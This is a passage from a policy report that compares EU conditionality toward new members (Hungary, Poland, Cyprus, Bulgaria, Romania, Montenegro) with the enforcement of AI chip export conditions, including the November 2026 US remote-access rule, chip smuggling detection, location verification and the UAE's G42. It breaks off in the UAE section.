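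Both governments targeted judges. *The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries*, an analysis of V-Dem data for 18 countries, found that limits on free expression and the weakening of judicial control came first. Attacking the courts early makes other promises easier to break, because citizens and companies enforce most EU law in national courts.

Hungary lowered the retirement age of judges from 70 to 62, which removed about a tenth of them. The EU had no detailed rule on how a country must organise its courts, so the Commission sued for age discrimination. It won in November 2012, but by then the government had filled the posts, and few judges returned to their old jobs. Poland tried something similar with its Supreme Court in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice ordered a halt within months, before the change was complete, and Poland reinstated the judges. A penalty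 imposed after the breach is complete may compensate the victims without restoring the condition.

The end of conditionality cannot be the whole explanation. The V-Dem analysis also found backsliding in Serbia and Turkey, which had not joined and were still formally subject to the EU's conditions, while most new members did not backslide in this way. Serbia and Turkey had reason to doubt that the EU would admit them soon, so the external incentives model can explain their backsliding too. But domestic politics explains why Hungary backslid while Estonia and Slovenia, which joined on the same day, did not.

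Accession may even have made the problem worse. *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe* (Meyerrose, 2024) discusses research suggesting that the EU's efforts to promote democracy can have harmful side effects. To qualify for membership, governments had to push thousands of pages of law through parliament with little debate. This strengthened ministers at the expense of the parties and legislatures that should have restrained them.

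### Which conditions lasted

Candidates also agreed to close nuclear reactors, under the same kind of treaty that covered their courts. The EU considered several Soviet-designed reactors in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia unsafe. Bulgaria shut two at Kozloduy on the last day of 2006, hours before it joined. Lithuania and Slovakia had deadlines after entry and met them, though the closures were unpopular. Lithuania shut its last reactor, at Ignalina, at the end of 2009, when the reactor was supplying most of the country's electricity.

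The commitment was seriously tested in January 2009, when Russia's dispute with Ukraine cut off gas supplies and the Slovak government announced that it would restart a reactor it had just closed. The gas returned before the government had restarted the reactor, and it dropped the plan. The EU was paying much of the cost of dismantling the plants, anyone could see whether a reactor was running, and the treaty set a closure date that the Court of Justice could enforce.

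| Condition | After entry | Ease of checking | Cost to the government of keeping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing EU directives | Mostly kept | Easy | Usually low |
| Closing reactors | Kept | Very easy | High, but partly paid by the EU |
| Applying labour rules | Often neglected | Hard | Moderate |
| Controlling corruption | Often reversed | Hard | High for politicians who benefit |
| Keeping courts independent | Reversed in Hungary and Poland | Moderate, with no agreed measure | High for a government that wants fewer limits |

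Each condition that lasted either placed little burden on the government or was one where a breach would be visible and the EU could penalize it without unanimity. Cost alone does not explain the pattern, since closing Ignalina was expensive. Ease of checking does not explain it either. Everyone could see what was happening to Hungary's courts, but until the 2020s the EU had no penalty for breaches of judicial independence that it could impose without unanimity.

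Among conditions on compute, removing Chinese network equipment is more like closing a reactor, while refusing profitable customers for years is more like controlling corruption. A supplier should therefore be wary of treating a recipient's good record on removing equipment as evidence that it will keep refusing those customers.

### Cyprus: a condition dropped before entry

Cyprus has been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military regime in Greece. Its internationally recognised government, run by Greek Cypriots, applied to join the EU in 1990. Many European leaders hoped the prospect of membership would help reunite the island. But Greece threatened to veto the whole eastern enlargement if Cyprus was left out, and in December 1999 EU leaders decided that a settlement would not be a precondition for entry.

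Both communities voted on a United Nations reunification plan on 24 April 2004, a week before Cyprus was due to join the EU. About 65 per cent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted it and 76 per cent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Greek Cypriots were going to enter the EU however they voted. For Turkish Cypriots, rejection meant that EU law and most of the benefits of membership would not reach the north. Cyprus joined divided on 1 May and was still divided twenty years later.

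The two votes do not measure the effect of the dropped condition, because the plan offered different things to each side. Many Greek Cypriots objected to its limits on the return of refugees and to the Turkish troops who would have stayed. Some would have voted no even if that had delayed Cyprus's entry. Still, the EU had given up its means of persuading them more than four years before the vote.

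Once Cyprus joined, the bargaining positions reversed. The EU could no longer offer it membership in return for compromise, and Cyprus could now block Turkey's application. In 2009, Cyprus announced that it would hold up six chapters of Turkey's accession talks.

The EU had a reasonable motive for dropping the condition. If entry had depended on a settlement, Turkey and the Turkish Cypriot leadership could have kept Cyprus out by refusing to agree. The EU could instead have required something within the Cypriot government's control, such as supporting a plan that UN mediators judged fair. A chip supplier faces the same choice when it decides whether to hold an operator responsible for everything its customers do or only for how it screens and monitors them.

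### Bulgaria and Romania: monitoring after entry

Bulgaria and Romania were not ready to join the EU in 2004, and the EU still doubted their courts and anti-corruption efforts when they joined in January 2007. Their treaty contained a "super safeguard" clause that allowed the EU to postpone their entry, but only by a year, after which both would have joined anyway. The EU never used it, although the Commission thought further progress was needed, as Gateva recounts in *Post-accession conditionality*.

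The EU admitted Bulgaria and Romania and kept monitoring them under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism. The Commission set six benchmarks for Bulgaria and four for Romania, and published regular reports on their progress. For three years after entry, it could also release other members from having to recognise the two countries' court judgments, but it never used this power.

Gateva compared the EU's tools before and after accession and concluded that the conditions imposed afterward had serious limitations. The EU monitored countries in as much detail as before, but a good report no longer brought them closer to membership. In the earlier enforcement formula, the EU had kept *d*, the chance of detecting a breach, but lost most of *L*, the loss it could impose.

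EU governments and the Commission therefore looked for substitutes. In 2008 the Commission froze hundreds of millions of euros for Bulgaria over fraud and mismanagement, and Bulgaria permanently lost €220 million of it. From 2011, several governments, led by the Netherlands, kept Bulgaria and Romania out of the passport-free Schengen area, although both had met the technical requirements and membership had no legal link to the monitoring. Levitz and Pop-Eleches add, as a third influence, that Bulgarians and Romanians who could now work and travel in western Europe might expect more of their own governments.

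Romania responded far more than Bulgaria. Its anti-corruption prosecutors won convictions against ministers, members of parliament and a former prime minister, while Bulgaria convicted few senior officials. When a new Romanian government tried to decriminalise some official misconduct by decree in 2017, hundreds of thousands of people protested and the government withdrew the decree. The two countries were under the same monitoring and faced the same exclusion from Schengen, so much of the difference must have had domestic causes. The EU's reports seem to have helped most where prosecutors and voters were already willing to use them.

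Schengen membership also became a poor incentive over time. Austria blocked both countries from joining in 2022 over irregular migration, a problem that prosecuting corrupt politicians would not solve. The Commission ended the monitoring in September 2023, and the countries became full members of Schengen in January 2025, eighteen years after joining the EU. Leverage improvised after entry can last a long time, but other governments can use it for their own purposes.

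### Hungary: money withheld from a member

Article 7 failed against Hungary and Poland because each promised to protect the other. The EU then created a penalty that did not need unanimity. A regulation in force since January 2021 lets the Council, where national ministers vote, suspend EU money when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. Suspension needs a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 countries that together have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

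The regulation protects the EU budget, not democracy in general, so the EU has to link a breach to how a country spends EU funds. In December 2022 the Council used it for the first time, freezing about €6.3 billion for Hungary, or 55 per cent of the funding for three regional development programmes. The Commission had proposed 65 per cent, but Hungary partly bargained the penalty down by dropping its vetoes on aid to Ukraine and a minimum tax on companies.

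The EU was also withholding other money under separate rules, including Hungary's share of the pandemic recovery fund. In December 2023 the Commission unlocked about €10.2 billion after Hungary passed a law strengthening the body that oversees its judges. It announced this the day before a summit at which leaders needed Orbán not to block entry talks with Ukraine. The Commission said Hungary had met the conditions, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued the Commission.

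Orbán's government changed some laws and accepted the rest of the freeze. Commitments expire if they stay suspended long enough, and Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 and a similar amount a year later. Péter Magyar defeated Orbán in the April 2026 election. He had made recovering the money a priority, according to Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026).

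The new government said it had amended more than 100 pieces of legislation within months, Xinhua reported in *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026). The Council approved the release of the remaining €4.2 billion in October. It also lifted restrictions on Hungarian universities, which may rejoin the EU's student exchange and research programmes in spring 2027. As of 12 November, the Commission had not yet approved about €10 billion in pandemic money but was expected to do so within a week, according to Euronews' *Commission set to approve Hungary’s €10bn in post-pandemic aid* (2026).

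Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the decision showed that "reforms deliver results". The freeze did give Magyar's government a reason to act quickly. But it had been in place for more than three years under Orbán without securing the main reforms, as research on World Bank lending would predict for a government whose interests conflicted with them. The lost money may have helped Magyar win, though Hungarian voters also had a weak economy and sixteen years of one government to consider. If it did, the freeze worked by helping to replace the government it was aimed at rather than persuading it to reform.

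In Poland, by contrast, the EU acted before the reforms were made. After Law and Justice lost power, the Commission cleared the way in February 2024 for up to €137 billion, largely on the basis of the new government's plan to repair the courts. Much of the plan then stalled because Poland's president, an ally of the previous government, would not sign the necessary laws. In Hungary, Magyar's party had the votes to change the laws before the Council released the money. Both new governments wanted the reforms, but Poland's could not enact them, and the EU had less left to offer whoever was blocking them because it had already agreed to the funding.

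### New safeguards for the next members

The EU is now trying to write better penalties into the entry terms. The European Commission's *2025 Enlargement Package shows progress towards EU membership for key enlargement partners* (2025) called for stronger safeguards against backsliding in future accession treaties. The Commission followed with fuller proposals on 6 October 2026, but by early December the EU had adopted none of the measures in the table.

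| Measure | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| A longer period in which the EU can act on problems in areas such as the internal market and justice | Commission proposal |
| Suspension of a new member's vote in the Council, and of EU funds, after serious backsliding | Commission proposal, with informal draft legal texts |
| Ten years of probation for Montenegro | Under negotiation among governments |
| Continued monitoring of Montenegro after entry | In the draft accession treaty |
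| Limits on farm support and market access for Ukraine | Commission proposal |

CeSPI's *The European Commission is preparing new proposals to reform the enlargement process* (2026) notes that earlier safeguard clauses generally expired three years after entry. For Hungary and Poland, a three-year clause would have lapsed in 2007, before the trouble in either country. A ten-year clause would have covered the start of Hungary's decline but not Poland's. The Commission's original idea of 15 years would have covered both, but governments disagreed over it and over suspending votes, according to Euronews' *EU begins talks on tougher safeguards with Montenegro* (2026). By 19 November, governments were moving towards ten years, according to Euronews' *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU* (2026).

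*Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union* (Spieker, 2026) likens the suspension of votes to Article 7, but with a broader scope and much lower thresholds. The proposal is meant to lower the thresholds, because a threat that needs 26 governments to agree is a weak deterrent. Spieker, a legal scholar, objects that the clauses would apply only to new members and so violate the equality of member states and their citizens. He also doubts that an accession treaty can lawfully make so large a change.

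*Wider Always Meant Unequal* (Díez Sánchez, 2026) replies that enlargement has always produced lasting inequalities between old and new members, some with the Court's approval. For example, the countries that joined in 2004 started with a quarter of the normal farm payments, and older members could restrict workers from those countries for up to seven years. But these limits protected the older members' budgets and labour markets, ended on schedule, and did not depend on how the new members behaved.

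Candidates will have no say on the safeguards, according to Euronews' *EU candidates will not have a say on anti-Orbán safeguards* (2026). The EU can impose them because Montenegro still wants to join, and this leverage is the main advantage of settling conditions before access. But the bargaining experiments suggest that people comply less willingly with terms they did not help set. BiEPAG's *Fair Safeguards for Montenegro’s EU Accession Treaty* (2026), a brief from a group of Balkan policy researchers, recommends safeguards that reassure existing members without creating a prolonged second-tier membership.

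Some governments also question what extra monitoring would add, according to Euronews' *Commission wants to keep monitoring Montenegro after it joins the EU* (2026). Bulgaria's experience supports their doubts about monitoring on its own. The reports would carry more weight if a majority of governments could respond to them by suspending a country's votes or money.

### Membership in phases

Phased membership withholds some rights until a country has earned them, whereas safeguards remove rights after a breach. The Commission and national governments increasingly favour bringing candidates into parts of the EU, such as areas of the single market, before they join. Anghel (2026), in *Enlargement*, sees agreement in Brussels on staged integration with strict conditions and money tied to results, but continuing disputes over funding, governance and timing.

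Other plans would admit a country but delay some of its powers. When the EU agreed to open a new round of talks with Ukraine and Moldova in June 2026, the Kyiv Post described proposals running over 15 years to limit new members' votes on the budget, security and foreign policy. Marta Kos, the enlargement commissioner, supported them, as did France and Germany. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, has suggested making Ukraine an "associated member", a status that does not exist in the EU treaties. The European Parliament's *Institutional consequences of the EU enlargement negotiations* accepts phased arrangements and transition periods in particular policy fields, as long as they stay within the existing treaties.

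Ukraine wants to join the EU for its security and cannot wait for every court reform, while existing members fear another government that uses its veto as Orbán did. *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026), from CEP, a Belgrade think tank that helped develop a model of staged accession, argues that stronger safeguards would let the EU welcome newcomers "without undue delay" while keeping them in check.

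Phasing would work only if each new right depended on conduct. If Ukraine received its full vote automatically after 15 years, Steunenberg and Dimitrova's problem would return, because the government would have little to gain by reforming before a date it already knew. If existing members had to agree unanimously to each step, one of them could hold Ukraine back over an unrelated quarrel, as Austria did with Schengen. Deciding each step by qualified majority, based on published criteria, would avoid both problems, but governments would have to give up a veto they have often found useful.

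## What can be withheld or taken back after the chips arrive

Hungary had been in the EU for 18 years before the other members first froze its EU funding under the new budget rules. A chip supplier can act sooner, because most data centre operators still want something from it after the first delivery. In the bargaining model, *w* is how much the recipient values what the supplier can still withhold. It is set at an illustrative 50 in most of the earlier examples, but its real size varies widely, mainly with how many more chips the recipient plans to buy.

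### Five ways to put pressure on an operator

The supplier's government can, within days, refuse licences for the next generation of chips. This has little effect at first on an operator with a working data centre, and the threat of it has no effect on an operator that has finished building. The cost to the supplier depends on the market. Nvidia's interim chief executive said in November 2026 that demand far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). While that lasts, Nvidia can sell a refused batch to someone else, but in a glut it would lose the revenue.

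Nvidia can also set its own conditions for customers that want more chips. Early that month it reportedly told cloud companies abroad to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

Refusing repairs and software updates takes longer to hurt the operator. AI chips run on software that the operator already has, and its own technicians can usually swap a faulty chip for a spare. Chipmaking machines need much more attention from their manufacturers. When the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories in October 2022, American equipment makers pulled their engineers out of the memory maker YMTC within days. Without updates, AI chips gradually lose support for new models and tools. They also miss security fixes, which makes model weights easier to steal, so a supplier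 that withholds updates may undermine one of its own security conditions.

American export law continues to cover a chip after delivery. Sending it to another country, or changing its user or purpose within the same country, can require a new licence. Imposing these rules costs the supplier almost nothing, but enforcement is slow and works best against companies with assets or customers in the United States. BIS found that Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, had shipped drives to Huawei without the required licences between August 2020 and September 2021. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million, which BIS put at more than twice the profit on those sales. Under the enforcement formula, a penalty of twice the gain deters only a company that thinks it has more than a 50 per cent chance of paying it.

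Blacklisting is quicker. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, and from the day of publication American suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled technology. The suppliers lose a customer, and the company's government may retaliate. A committee of several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Good conduct therefore may not get a listed company off the list, which gives it little reason to start complying.

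Blacklisting also has less effect on a company that can manage without American suppliers. BIS blacklisted the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in January 2025, but it kept releasing competitive models and sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange a year later. The United States has also traded away blacklisting restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, but in November it suspended that rule for a year under a trade truce with Beijing.

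Cutting off rented access is the fastest of the five, since an operator can close an account in minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the email and office software of Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service within days. The case involved office software rather than compute, but it shows that a provider can act quickly and soon come under pressure to reverse. A compute provider that cut off a customer would lose the rent until it found another, and the customer would keep anything it had already downloaded, including the weights of a finished model.

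### How fast an installed stock loses value

A recipient that can get no more chips still has the ones it bought, and they wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100s in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would fail in a year. Many of these faults were probably repairable, so the share lost for good should be lower, although older chips may fail more often.

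Company accounts also imply a gradual decline. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, while Amazon cut its figure for some equipment from six years to five in 2025. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy assumed a working life of three to five years, so Amazon's five-year figure is at the top of their range and Alphabet's is a year above it.

The chips lose their competitive value much faster. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon be unable to compete at the frontier. But training methods also improve. Epoch also estimated that year that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. The developer can therefore train better models each year on the same chips, even while falling behind the frontier.

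The table combines these rates for a developer that starts level with the leaders. It assumes that 9 per cent of chips fail each year and are not replaced, and that the leaders' computing power grows 4.5-fold.

| Years after the cut-off | Chips still working | Computing power as a share of the leaders' | Effective computing power for reaching a fixed level of ability (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
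| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 20% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 83% | 4% | 6.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8% | 17 |

A cut-off is therefore a severe penalty for a company that wants to build the world's best models, but a mild one for a company that rents out chips to run existing ones. It also works less well for safety conditions than for conditions meant to preserve an American lead. Suppose the supplier is worried about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. If the recipient can learn the newer methods, then two years after a cut-off it could train a model that would have needed almost seven times the chips it had when the cut-off began, so it could still build the dangerous model.

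These rates also allow a rough estimate of *w*. Suppose an operator has a single data centre whose chips are worth 100 to it, spread evenly over four years. If 9 per cent of the chips fail each year and the supplier refuses all spares and repairs, the operator loses about 17. Suppose another operator plans to buy a similar batch in each of the next three years, each worth 60 more to it than its fallback. If it values a gain at 10 per cent less for each year it has to wait, losing those batches would leave it about 146 worse off.

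If there is a 30 per cent chance that the supplier carries out its threat, the first operator would accept a late condition that costs it up to 5, and the second would accept one that costs it up to 44. Only the second operator would therefore accept the condition that cost 20 in the earlier examples.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

In November 2026 the United States imposed a new condition on data centres that already had their chips. Until then, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could often rent one abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in January 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

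The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips but still leaves the rental itself uncontrolled. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The Bureau reviews applications case by case. Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt.

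A volume counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the January rule also used. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers, but only about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds together data centres that are linked to work as one.

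This is small by the standards of leading American developers, some of which train on more than 100,000 chips, but it is enough for serious work. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model in 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have the same processing score as the H200. A cluster at the threshold could repeat that run in about five months.

The rule treats three groups of data centres differently:

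- A data centre that is still waiting for chips cannot get them without a licence if it will serve these customers above the threshold.
- A data centre that takes on such customers later needs a licence at that point, even if its chips arrived years earlier. The duty falls on whoever owns or operates it, whether or not they took part in the original sale.
- A data centre that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

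The change-of-use clause for the second group helps with attribution, one of the four tests of an enforceable condition, because an operator cannot escape responsibility by showing that someone else imported the chips. The clause also turns a one-off check at export into a continuing duty.

The third group is the current test of a condition imposed late. The stated penalty is the loss of future chips, so it depends almost entirely on *w*. In that clause, BIS does not threaten to switch off the data centre or take back its hardware, and it has no practical means of doing either.

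### The legal dispute over earlier deployments

American export rules count a change in an item's user or purpose as a transfer within a country. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after 19 November has therefore made a transfer that BIS can license, while one that was already serving them has made no such change. This may be why, under the rule, continuing that service could lead to future restrictions but is not itself a breach.

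The rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, according to Morrison Foerster. Operators can cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions in their defence. If the earlier deployments broke the law, BIS can threaten operators with fines and prosecution; otherwise, its only leverage is withholding future exports.

Congress could give BIS clearer powers by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let it control remote access directly, without having to identify a new transfer of chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. In mid-November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they thought this bill or a similar one was likely to advance, because Jensen Huang, the best-known opponent of chip restrictions, had just resigned from Nvidia. Huang returned later that month,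 and the bill had not become law by early December.

Who wrote the November rule also matters for *p*, the chance that the United States would carry out its threat. BIS normally writes its own rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen this happen before. BIS had gone many months without blacklisting a Chinese company, so operators may take the threat more seriously with more powerful parts of the government behind it.

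### Licences for five countries

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies that are headquartered in the US or have a US ultimate parent are exempt if suppliers file reports (monthly, according to Stan). Chips already in transit when the rule took effect may still be delivered, under certain conditions, if they arrive by 21 December.

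The United States also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia sells far more to the United States than it spends on American chips, so the threat of import restrictions can make *w* much larger. But the threat also puts companies that have nothing to do with AI at risk, and they will press both governments to settle.

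A blanket requirement also means that an operator in Thailand with no Chinese customers now has to wait for a licence because of what other operators in the region might do. It faces this delay whether or not it behaves well, so it has less incentive to behave well unless BIS approves honest applicants quickly.

### The first three weeks

Suppliers reacted before the deadline. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean report cited in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not ship servers already on order, and banks paused loans for related projects. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

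Sellers also began offering thousands of B300s. Stan reported that Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for AI hardware, told CNBC these offers were a direct result of the rule. Data centres in Asia have tried to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices have dipped.

In the bargaining model, an operator's cost *c* is what it loses by replacing its Chinese tenants. Suppose they pay 30 and other tenants would pay 24, so that *c* is 6. The single-site operator would keep them because *c* exceeds its ceiling of 5, while the expanding operator, whose ceiling is 44, would replace them. If many operators look for new tenants at once and the rent those tenants pay falls to 10, *c* rises to 20, and the expanding operator still complies. So far, the news fits this account of companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia.

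But most of it concerns chips whose delivery the supplier could still stop. Two of CNBC's sources said the B300s were meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, so many may never have been installed there. The halted servers had not shipped. This is good evidence that a government can block access it has not yet granted. Better evidence about installed chips will come after 17 February, by which time operators will have had to apply for licences, drop their customers, or carry on and risk the penalty.

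On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reported that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and use data centres abroad mainly to run them.

### Who would notice a breach

These levers work only if the supplier notices a breach. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is roughly 750,000 chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. Both estimates are uncertain, but even the lower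 one implies that inspectors missed many chips.

Nanos and colleagues point to trade statistics as public evidence. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records sending to China. Some of the gap reflects different counting methods, because China counts where goods were made and Taiwan counts where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers, but the average price in some of this trade is $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which suggests AI hardware. In the enforcement formula, statistics like these raise *d*, the chance of detecting a breach, but do little to raise *a*, the chance of attributing it to a particular company.

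Attribution usually requires a visit. In recent years BIS has carried out somewhat more than a thousand checks a year on how foreign buyers use American goods, ranging from aircraft parts to chemicals. According to Grunewald and Fist, a single BIS officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025. In China, BIS needs the Commerce Ministry to arrange each visit. Since 2022, BIS has been able to restrict a company's access to American goods if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, which gives the company a reason to lobby for the visit.

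Once inspectors are inside a data centre, they can check for missing chips without counting every one. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing and the inspectors ask to see 59 chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to ask for about 300 to have the same chance. The size of the data centre makes little difference to these numbers.

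Checking who uses the chips is harder. Inspectors need customer contracts, payment records and logs, and have to work out who owns each customer. The operator holds most of this information, and an operator that is breaking the rules has a reason to hide it. The November rule requires suppliers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, so the operator does the first check itself.

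Infrequent visits do little to deter a breach of this kind. Suppose BIS visits a tenth of data centres each year and a visit uncovers half of breaches. An operator that breaks its promise then has a 5 per cent chance of being detected each year, or about 19 per cent over four years. If BIS attributes 80 per cent of the breaches it detects and punishes half of those, the penalty must be more than 13 times the gain to deter the operator. A penalty of five times the gain was enough when the supplier detected half of all breaches.

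Host governments could help enforce the conditions, because they can inspect data centres on their own territory without another government's permission. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to give it 30 days' notice before exporting or transshipping American AI chips. The penalties threatened in the November rule give other governments a reason to do the same. But host governments also want data centre investment, and may not look very hard for violations that could put it at risk.

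### Checking where a chip is

Some researchers want to replace part of this inspection with messages from the chips. A trusted server at a known location sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key unique to it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply in 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server and cannot be in mainland China.

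A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy, but it gives the supplier a reason to ask questions or send an inspector. The method would help a small inspectorate decide which sites to visit. It cannot show who is using the chip, so it does almost nothing about remote access, the main concern of the November rule.

Parts of this technology are already in use, while others exist only as designs or bills.

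| Mechanism | What it does | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Secret identity keys | Let a chip prove which chip it is | Deployed in recent Nvidia data centre chips |
| Tracking devices in server shipments | Follow selected shipments | Used by US authorities in some cases, Reuters reported in 2025 |
| Nvidia's location software | Estimates where chips are if the customer installs it | Shown to customers in late 2025 as a voluntary option |
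| Compulsory location checks | Would make location checks a condition of export | Proposed in the Chip Security Act |
| Renewable authorisation | Would slow or stop a chip whose permission had lapsed | Proposed by researchers |

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The Commerce and Defense departments would also study whether to require further mechanisms.

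### Chips that need permission to run

Location checks help with detection, and renewable authorisation would add a penalty. In offline licensing, one form of renewable authorisation, the manufacturer builds a counter and a verification key into the chip. The licensing body signs a message that names the chip and grants it a number of operations. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to its counter and counts down as it works. When the counter reaches zero, the chip needs another signed message to keep running normally. The operator cannot forge a message because only the licensing body has the signing key.

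An allowance of about 6 × 10²¹ operations would last 90 days on an H200 working at 40 per cent of its top speed. Intel has sold server processors with some features that customers could pay to unlock later, so signed permissions have a commercial precedent. It is much harder to make them resist tampering by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

Such a chip would greatly increase *w* for a recipient with no plans to expand, because the supplier could withhold the installed chips as well as the spares. In the earlier example, the single-site operator would lose its whole gain of 60 over its fallback if the supplier stopped its chips soon after delivery, compared with 17 if the supplier could refuse only spares. If the supplier stopped the chips halfway through their life, the operator would lose about 30.

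The threat of a shutdown would still have to be credible. With a 30 per cent chance of a shutdown, the operator would accept a condition costing at most 18 at the start, so it would still reject one costing 20. A shutdown can be more likely here because the permission lapses unless someone renews it, as with the annual licences for the Korean chipmakers. But officials might hesitate to let a hospital's or a bank's computers stop because of a dispute over customer records.

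The supplier also has to build the mechanism into the chip before shipping it. Software might add location checks to chips that already have identity keys, if the operator agrees to install it, but a counter that the operator cannot remove has to be in the hardware. So even a supplier that prefers to negotiate most conditions later would have to settle this one before shipping.

Nvidia opposes anything that could disable its chips remotely. In an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer argued that such controls would create weaknesses for hackers and hostile states to exploit. This is a serious objection to renewable authorisation. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue unlimited permissions, and a flaw in the counter could stop thousands of data centres at once. The objection applies much less to a location check, which only helps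 establish where a chip is and cannot stop it from working.

Even discussing these controls can make buyers trust a supplier less. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese authorities later discouraged purchases. They also wanted to promote domestic chips, so the security complaint may have been partly a pretext.

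Governments with no such motive could have the same worry, since a chip that needs Washington's permission every 90 days gives Washington influence over their hospitals, banks and armed forces. Some would pay less for it, and some would consider Huawei's chips, though Huawei could supply only the smaller buyers. A supplier could reassure them by letting a neutral body hold the signing key and by publishing the grounds for refusing a renewal. These steps would make it harder for the supplier to use renewals to press unrelated demands, which would probably make its security conditions easier to enforce.

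## Do suppliers use the leverage they keep? The United Arab Emirates, 2023 to 2026

Since October 2023, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Over the next three years, the United States gave G42, the UAE's leading AI company, access to those chips in several steps. Until July 2026, the United States held back many more chips than it released, so it had plenty of leverage to enforce security conditions.

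| Date | What G42 or the UAE did | What the United States granted | What it could still withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | G42 cut ties with Chinese firms and removed Huawei equipment | Some licences for Nvidia chips | Most of the chips G42 wanted |
| May 2025 | The UAE promised investment and protection against diversion | A public agreement, but no licences | All the chips in the agreement |
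| October 2025 | The UAE agreed to reciprocal investment | Licences for American companies in the UAE | All of G42's share |
| November 2025 | G42 said its compliance system would govern the chips | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 | About 90 per cent of G42's expected share |
| July 2026 | The UAE reaffirmed its investment promises | Licence-free chips for G42 until April 2027 | Renewal after that date |

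### Removing Huawei

American intelligence officials had worried for years about G42's dealings with Chinese companies. Officials at one point evaluated G42 for the BIS blacklist, according to *American National Security For Sale*, a report by Senate Banking Democrats, who oppose the Trump administration. G42 therefore risked losing access to all American technology, including the new chips.

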